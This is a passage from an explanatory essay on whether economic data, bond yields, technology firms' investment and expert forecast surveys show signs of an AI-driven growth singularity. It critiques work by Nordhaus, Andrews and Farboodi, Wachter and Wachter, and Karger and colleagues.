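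This is a reasonable way to use the tests. The negative results are evidence against a singularity having been under way in 2015, and they make one soon afterwards somewhat less likely. They can't rule out a change caused by machines that didn't exist when Nordhaus collected his data.

### Straight lines and curves

Nordhaus extended the capital share in a straight line, although his model predicts acceleration. A curve could bring the projected date much closer, depending on its shape.

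A share can't rise above 100 percent, so it usually follows an S-curve. The natural way to project capital's share is to assume that its ratio to labour's share grows at a constant percentage rate. The Stanford lab does something similar when it converts shares to a logarithmic scale. A rise of 0.47 points a year from 40 percent means that this ratio grows by about 2 percent a year. The table shows how long capital's share would take to reach 80 percent.

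| Assumption | Years from 40 to 80 percent |
|---|---|
| Straight line, 0.47 points a year | 85 |
| Ratio keeps growing by 2 percent a year | 91 |
| Growth of the ratio doubles every 20 years | 41 |
| Growth of the ratio doubles every 10 years | 29 |

The ordinary S-curve gives a slightly later date than the straight line. The date would come earlier only if the ratio's growth sped up, as it would if machines improved or multiplied faster than before. The objection is correct in principle, but the data don't yet show this acceleration. If the ratio's growth had been doubling every ten years since 2015, capital's share would now be rising by about a point a year, but the lab describes the share as continuing its old trend.

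### Growth that official statistics miss

Official statistics could also miss a singularity if they failed to count most of the new output. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, argued in 2015 that Silicon Valley was producing an explosion of productivity that nobody had a good way to measure.

Nordhaus replied that most information technology goes to businesses, where such errors largely correct themselves. If better software lets an airline fly more passengers with the same planes, the extra passengers appear in the airline's output, even if statisticians misjudge the software. In 2002 businesses bought 77 percent of the information technology sold in the United States, and consumers bought the rest, about 2.5 percent of GDP.

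He then assumed that official figures understated productivity growth in these consumer products by 10 percent a year, which he thought was surely an upper bound. He calculated that this would understate national productivity growth by 0.025 percent a year. The correct figure is 0.25 percent, which is 10 percent of 2.5 percent, and the error appears in both the 2015 and 2017 versions. A quarter of a point a year is large compared with productivity growth of about 1 percent, so his claim that mismeasurement "hardly makes a dent" in the productivity slowdown is too strong.

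Nordhaus's estimate for free internet services has a similar problem. In the 2015 paper, he assumed that 245 million American adults each spend an hour and a half a day online, a third of it for personal purposes, and that an hour of personal use is worth $9 more than what they would otherwise be doing. He put the total at about $135 billion a year, or 0.7 percent of GDP, and the missing growth at 0.04 points a year. But the same assumptions give about $400 billion, or roughly 2 percent of GDP, which is about 0.1 points a year when spread over 20 years.

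Even with both corrections, the missing growth is tiny compared with what a singularity would produce. If the economy were growing 20 percent a year while official data showed 2 percent, statisticians would be missing 18 percentage points every year. If all of that missing growth were in consumer spending on information technology, which is 2.5 percent of the economy, real output there would have to be growing about 700 percentage points a year faster than the official data show.

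Nordhaus also looked for signs of unmeasured technology in other industries. If firms were getting much better computers than the statistics recorded, their output would rise without a recorded cause, and measured productivity would grow faster in industries that use computers. From 1987 to 2014, productivity in the computer and electronics industry grew by about 8 percent a year, but productivity growth did not generally accelerate elsewhere. He relied on industries whose output is easy to measure, such as steel. The test would be less reliable today, because much of AI's use is in services such as health care and finance, where official measures of output are poor.

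Other economists take mismeasurement more seriously. *Evidence of Accelerating Mismeasurement of Growth and Inflation in the U.S.*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues that errors in measuring growth and prices have increased this century. Productivity growth may therefore have accelerated while official figures showed stagnation. The paper describes its evidence as very incomplete and the uncertainties as large. If it is right, Nordhaus's negative result for productivity is unreliable, but his figures for the capital and information shares are mostly unaffected.

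A deeper problem, which Kurzweil also raised, is that a free service adds nothing to GDP, however useful. Suppose people spend 1 percent of their income on legal advice, and AI then provides ten times as much advice for free. The lawyers find other work and people spend the money on other things. Measured output might hardly change, although everyone has gained a service that only some could afford before.

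Adding such gains to GDP would be difficult. Nordhaus gives the example of water. Compared with having no water at all, the present supply would have infinite value, because people would die without it. Statisticians would have to choose some other starting point, and the result would depend on their choice. He adds that earlier statistics also missed much of the value of anaesthetics, antibiotics and indoor plumbing, so counting free digital services without revising the earlier figures would create a false acceleration.

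GDP can also grow faster than living standards because it includes investment. If machines mostly built more machines, GDP could grow explosively while people ate, travelled and lived much as before. The faster growth would still be evidence of an economic singularity, but poor evidence that people were better off.

Physical quantities provide a check that doesn't depend on prices. Explosive growth in factories and data centres would be almost impossible without a surge in electricity use, and the Stanford lab finds that the growth of electricity generation has increased only slightly. So if there is a hidden boom, it must consist mostly of information and services.

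### Readings that would count as early evidence

Each indicator can move for reasons unrelated to a singularity. The table lists changes that would be hard to dismiss and what else might explain them.

| Change in the data | What would make it more convincing | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Capital's share of income rises by a point a year for several years | The extra income comes from machines and software | Higher rents or monopoly profits |
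| Productivity growth stays above its mid-twentieth-century peak | Industries outside computing also speed up | Recovery from a recession |
| Information capital takes a fast-growing share of all capital | Its price is falling at the same time | A shortage that makes chips expensive |
| Capital's share along the electronics supply chain approaches 100 percent | Production expands without more workers | Unusually high profits at chip makers |
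| Electricity generation grows several times faster than usual | Output grows along with it | Electric cars, or data centres that never pay off |

Chip prices help show why firms are spending more on computers. If spending rises while prices fall, firms are finding many new uses for computing, as a singularity requires. If spending rises because scarcity has pushed up chip prices, the shortage of computing is holding the economy back.

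The productivity test is hard to pass because productivity has grown quickly before. In Nordhaus's longer series, which starts in 1890, productivity growth peaked in the 1950s and slowed to 1.0 percent a year in 2000–2014. Doubling that rate would greatly benefit living standards but might only bring growth back towards its mid-century pace.

A singularity should also change these measures in a particular order, with investment in machines rising first, then capital's share of income, and finally output and productivity. In July 2026 the readings for investment and the capital share were positive, while those for output and productivity were neutral. This pattern could be the early stage of a singularity or an investment boom that ends in disappointment. Faster productivity growth in industries that buy AI, and not just in those that sell it, would be the clearest evidence for a singularity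 over a boom.

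## What investors and forecasters expect

National statistics describe past changes, but long-term bond prices and decisions to build data centres depend on what people expect. Bond prices give no clear sign that investors expect explosive growth. Technology firms, however, are spending as if AI equipment had become far more productive. In the most detailed survey so far, economists, AI experts and skilled forecasters mostly expected modest growth, even if AI advances rapidly.

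### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

Someone who expects to be ten times richer in ten years has little reason to save now, and might prefer to borrow and spend some of that money early. If most people feel this way, many want to borrow but few want to lend, so real interest rates (rates after inflation) rise until enough people are willing to lend.

Hanson's model of investment contained a simple version of this, in which savers required a return equal to their discount rate plus the growth of consumption. A fuller version is

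$$r \approx \rho + \gamma g + \lambda - \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma^2\sigma^2$$

where $r$ is the real interest rate, $\rho$ is people's impatience and $g$ is the expected growth of consumption per person. The number $\gamma$ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer. $\lambda$ is the yearly chance of an event after which money is worthless, such as human extinction. Uncertainty about growth, $\sigma$, lowers the rate because people save more when they are unsure of the future.

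If $\rho$ is 1 percent, $\gamma$ is 1 and there is no risk, growth of 2 percent a year gives a real interest rate of about 3 percent. If everyone were certain of 30 percent growth, the rate would be about 31 percent.

### The argument from low rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied this reasoning to AI in an online essay. If people believe AI will soon either make everyone rich or kill everyone, they should want to spend now. Either belief should raise long-term real interest rates, yet the rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. The essay suggested that either investors are right that transformative AI is unlikely within 30 to 50 years, or it will come much sooner than they expect. The later academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), derives the link between AI and interest rates from standard theory.

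Rates are still low by this measure. The yield on 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds was 2.7 percent in May 2026, according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026).

But low rates rule out less than they seem to. Suppose investors think growth will either stay at 2 percent a year or jump to 30 percent in ten years' time. With the same $\rho$ and $\gamma$ as before, the yield on a 30-year bond depends on how likely they think the jump is:

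| Chance of a jump to 30 percent growth | Real yield on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0 percent |
| 10 percent | 3.4 percent |
| 25 percent | 4.0 percent |
| 50 percent | 5.4 percent |
| Certain | 21.1 percent |

A bond's price reflects its average value across possible futures. If growth explodes, people will be so rich that the repayment hardly matters to them, so a 10 percent chance of explosive growth lowers the price by about 10 percent. Spread over 30 years, that adds only about a third of a percentage point to the yearly yield. Government borrowing or an ageing population could easily move long-term rates by as much. Low rates are therefore strong evidence that investors don't consider explosive growth nearly certain, but they don't show whether investors put the chance at zero or one in ten.

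The link between growth and interest rates is also less firmly established than the equation suggests. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, report that Chow and his co-authors found higher medium-term real rates in countries with higher growth and expected growth. Earlier studies, which used shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation, had found a weak or negative relationship. No large economy has sustained growth of 30 percent a year, so applying any such comparison to a singularity means extrapolating far beyond the data.

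Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". For instance, growth could bring new products worth saving for. A person who expected an effective treatment for ageing in 2040 might save more today, even if she expected to be much richer by then.

Others doubt that people who fear extinction would spend their savings. Such people might plan for survival, the only case in which their plans matter. In the standard model they would still save less, because part of what they save would probably go to waste, but it is unclear whether real people do.

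Markets could also be wrong. An investor who thinks so can bet that long-term rates will rise, but the bet pays off only if other investors change their minds before a disaster happens.

### Bond yields when new models come out

Because many things affect the level of interest rates, Andrews and Farboodi looked at how rates changed around the release of major AI models. The latest version of their study, from July 2026, covers 30 days between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released such a model.

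Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around these model releases, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks after the release. The fall usually began two or three weeks beforehand, perhaps because outside testers already had access to some of the models.

To test whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years and repeated the calculation. Using 15 trading days on either side of each release, they found that random dates seldom produced such a large fall. The result remained statistically significant after a correction for testing many kinds of bond at once, with a probability of about 4 percent under chance. With 30 days on either side, the probability was 13 percent, too high to rule out chance.

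They also sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where people publish forecasts. The median forecast date for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell mainly around those 17.

Good news about AI thus coincided with lower interest rates, the opposite of what we would expect if investors thought AI would raise growth. With $\gamma$ at two, the simplest model implies that the average release either lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that money no longer matters) by 0.098 percentage points.

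These numbers are hard to accept. Over 30 releases, they add up to a fall of 1.5 percentage points in expected growth, which is most of normal US growth. If the chance of an extreme outcome fell instead, it must have started at 2.9 percent a year or more, so investors once saw at least even odds of such an outcome within about 24 years. Unless the effect reverses after a few weeks, the simple model is probably missing something.

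Economists have suggested several reasons why falling bond yields may not mean that investors expect slower growth. The gains from AI may go to wealthy people who save much of their income and want safe bonds. People who rely on safe bonds may expect to lose out personally even if the economy grows faster. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, attribute the falling yields to an expectation that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Wachter and Wachter calculate that two extra percentage points of growth a year would leave US government debt at about 65 percent of GDP after 30 years, instead of 120 percent.

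The evidence for this last explanation is mixed. If investors thought the government had become safer, insurance against its default should have become cheaper, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in the price of that insurance. However, the contracts they looked at cover only five years, and most of the improvement in government finances would come later.

Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models, which stay on the developer's computers, but rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download. This could mean that investors care about who will receive the gains from AI as well as how large the gains will be.

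Writers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same pattern in yields. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered "No", based on an earlier version of the study that covered releases in 2023 and 2024. In the 2026 version, Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors do seem to take transformative AI seriously, because news about AI moves the price of assets with no direct connection to it. That seems right, but investors can take AI seriously without expecting it to cause explosive growth.

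Some professional investors also expect AI to lower rates for a while. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* argues that AI may increase demand for safe assets in the medium term even if it eventually raises growth. PIMCO manages bond funds, which gain value when rates fall, so it has an interest in clients expecting lower rates.

### What technology firms' spending implies

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. The total for 2026 will be about $755 billion, according to company guidance and analysts' estimates. Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for 2027 and ask how much more productive AI equipment must have become for this spending to break even.

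In their model, the best amount of equipment is proportional to productivity, so firms want twice as much if productivity doubles. They treat 2022 as a normal year, in which firms only replaced worn-out equipment. If a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, replacements worth $155 billion imply a stock worth $620 billion.

Now suppose productivity jumps by a factor of $x$. Between 2024 and 2027, firms have to replace a quarter of the old stock, expand the stock to $x$ times its former size, and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the three remaining years. Their total investment over the four years is $2,452 billion, so

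$$\frac{2{,}452}{620} = 0.25 + (x-1) + 0.75\,x$$

which gives an $x$ of about 2.7. The answer relies partly on the estimate for 2027, a year for which none of the firms had issued formal guidance. If spending in 2027 only matched that of 2026, $x$ would be 2.4.

AI produces about 3 percent of US output in the model, so making it 2.7 times as productive raises GDP by only about 5 percent. To allow for further breakthroughs, Wachter and Wachter add a 50 percent chance of another jump of the same size in each of two years, 2029 and 2030. This produces three scenarios:

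| Scenario | Further jumps | Assumed chance | Extra GDP | AI's share of GDP | Extra growth per year, 2024–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25 percent | 5 percent | 8 percent | 0.8 points |
| Transformative | 1 | 50 percent | 20 percent | 19 percent | 2.6 points |
| Singularity | 2 | 25 percent | 58 percent | 39 percent | 6.8 points |

(The last column spreads the extra GDP over seven years with compounding. Wachter and Wachter divide by seven instead, which gives 8.3 points in the singularity scenario.)

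Only the first jump comes from the investment data. The 50 percent chance was chosen to represent the greatest possible uncertainty, so the table doesn't mean that technology firms put the chance of a singularity at one in four. Even in the singularity scenario, total growth stays below 10 percent a year, while Davidson's threshold for explosive growth is 30 percent.

For the years after 2030, Wachter and Wachter infer expected growth from stock prices. Shareholders in large US companies received annual dividends of about 1 percent of the share price, and if they require a real return of 8 percent a year, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7 percent a year. In the model, this corresponds to a 4 percent chance of another jump each year. The AI sector then grows by about 7 percent a year on average, and the whole economy approaches that rate only once AI produces most of the economy's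 output. But companies also pay shareholders by buying back shares. If buybacks raised the total payout to 2.5 percent a year, the implied growth would be 5.5 percent.

Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the firms could be wrong, as telecommunications companies were in the late 1990s when they laid far more fibre-optic cable than customers needed. The five technology firms are also racing for the same customers, and each may be investing as if it will win. When Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for individual firms, the implied jump ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. Spending on this scale is better evidence of belief than a press release, because the firms lose the money if they are mistaken, but it is not proof that the productivity gain has happened. (Jonathan Wachter works for Point72, an investment firm, which could have its own stake in AI shares.)

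Their model also weakens the argument from low interest rates. With risk aversion of three, the singularity scenario raises the safe real interest rate only from 3.6 to 4.2 percent. People expect to be richer, which raises the rate, but they are also less certain about the future, so they save more, which pushes it back down. Bond yields could therefore look normal even while firms prepared for a boom.

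### Asking people directly

People who disagree about future growth may disagree about AI or about economics. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) saw this as the main problem, so in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* they asked for forecasts of US growth under three descriptions of what AI can do by the end of 2030.

| Scenario | Software | Robots | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
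| Slow | AI can do half of the freelance jobs that take a person a day | Some can unload a dishwasher | 39 percent |
| Moderate | AI can do almost all freelance jobs that take five days | They wash dishes as fast as people, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can | 47 percent |
| Rapid | AI is better than any freelance engineer | They can help in any home or factory | 14 percent |

An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable at it as people are today. The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it.

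The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, and the questions took about eight hours to answer. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Superforecasters are people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments. Here are the median forecasts of yearly GDP growth:

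| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid AI progress | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 percent | 3.3 percent | 2.5 percent | 3.5 percent |
| AI experts | 2.5 percent | 3.7 percent | 3.0 percent | 5.3 percent |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 percent | 3.7 percent | 2.5 percent | 4.0 percent |
| General public | 2.4 percent | 3.5 percent | 2.8 percent | 4.5 percent |

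Even the highest figure, 5.3 percent, is less than a fifth of Davidson's threshold. The economists' forecast for rapid progress is also much closer to the slower of Jones and Tonetti's two simulated paths. The economists do expect other large changes. If progress is rapid, they think only 55 percent of adults would be working or looking for work in 2050, down from 62 percent now.

When economists explained their forecasts, they most often said that new technology takes decades to spread, as electricity and personal computers did. They also mentioned trade wars, an ageing population, and shortages of energy and chips.

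Medians can hide a minority who expect something extreme, so Karger and colleagues also combined each group's forecasts into a single range. If AI progress is rapid, the chance that growth exceeds 10 percent a year in 2045–2049 is about 5 percent for economists, 6 percent for superforecasters, 7 percent for the public and 10 percent for AI experts. Without that assumption, it is about 1 percent or less in every group. These figures are rough because respondents gave only three points of their range, and Karger and colleagues filled in the rest with a bell curve, which gives little probability to extreme outcomes.

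Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement among experts concerned the economic effects of a given level of AI, whereas the economist Cunningham had argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's effect on growth mainly because they disagree about how good AI will become. The finding implies that even an accurate forecast of when AI will match people would leave much of the dispute about growth unresolved. Such forecasts are also unstable. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Wachter and Wachter cite, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous survey.

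The respondents may have been too cautious about AI itself. METR estimated in May 2026 that one model had an even chance of completing tasks that take skilled people 16 hours or more, while in the slow scenario, AI can do half of the one-day software jobs by the end of 2030. METR's tasks are not freelance jobs, and a 50 percent success rate is below human reliability, but the 39 percent chance that economists gave to slow progress now looks high, at least for software. Moving all of that probability to the rapid scenario would still change their growth forecasts little, because the median economist expects only 3.5 percent growth even in that scenario.

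The survey has other limitations. Only about 3 percent of invited experts completed it, and the economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited. Karger and colleagues adjusted for experience and location, which had little effect on the results. They gave prizes for the best explanations, not accuracy. Nobody can check the forecasts for 2025–2029 until about 2030, or the longer-range ones until about 2050. The superforecasters earned their reputation on geopolitical questions, and nobody has a track record in forecasting growth after machines surpass people at most tasks. Economists' reliance on past growth rates would have served them well for 150 years, but it would also make them slow to notice the first real departure from those rates.

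### Scenarios, predictions and probabilities

The figures that people quote in this debate often answer different questions.

| Source | Figure | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 30 percent | A growth rate that counts as explosive, not the chance of reaching it |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | About 50 percent | Chance of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can replace human labour broadly |
| Karger and colleagues | 5 percent | Economists' chance of US growth above 10 percent in 2045–2049 if AI progress is rapid |
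| Wachter and Wachter | 25 percent | Assumed chance of two further jumps in AI productivity |
| Anthropic | 15 percent | Yearly growth in the most extreme of its 2026 scenarios |

Erdil and Besiroglu's 50 percent and the economists' 5 percent reflect different assumptions as well as different levels of optimism. Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate covers the period to 2100 and assumes AI that can do nearly everything people do. The economists were forecasting one five-year period, and in their rapid scenario people are still better at some tasks. In models with weak links, most of the difference in growth can depend on those last tasks. On the other hand, the economists' figure is for growth above 10 percent, a much lower threshold than Erdil and Besiroglu's 30 percent.

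Anthropic does not present its scenario of 15 percent annual growth as a prediction. At that rate an economy doubles every five years, which no large rich country has done, but the rate is only half of Davidson's threshold. Elon Musk has predicted similar growth. Wachter and Wachter quote him as saying in May 2026 that the economy would probably be twice its current size in five or six years, which implies growth of 12 to 15 percent a year.

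People who run AI companies see new systems before anyone else, so their views on what AI can do deserve some weight. They have no comparable advantage in judging how quickly hospitals, builders or governments will use it. They also need investors to expect very large profits, which gives them a reason to forecast high growth.

In October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, claimed that the singularity had begun. If he meant that AI systems are helping to build better AI systems, the claim can't be refuted with national statistics, because this could go on for some time before it affected output. The claim would be premature if he meant economic growth, since the Stanford tracker's July 2026 readings for output and productivity growth were both neutral.
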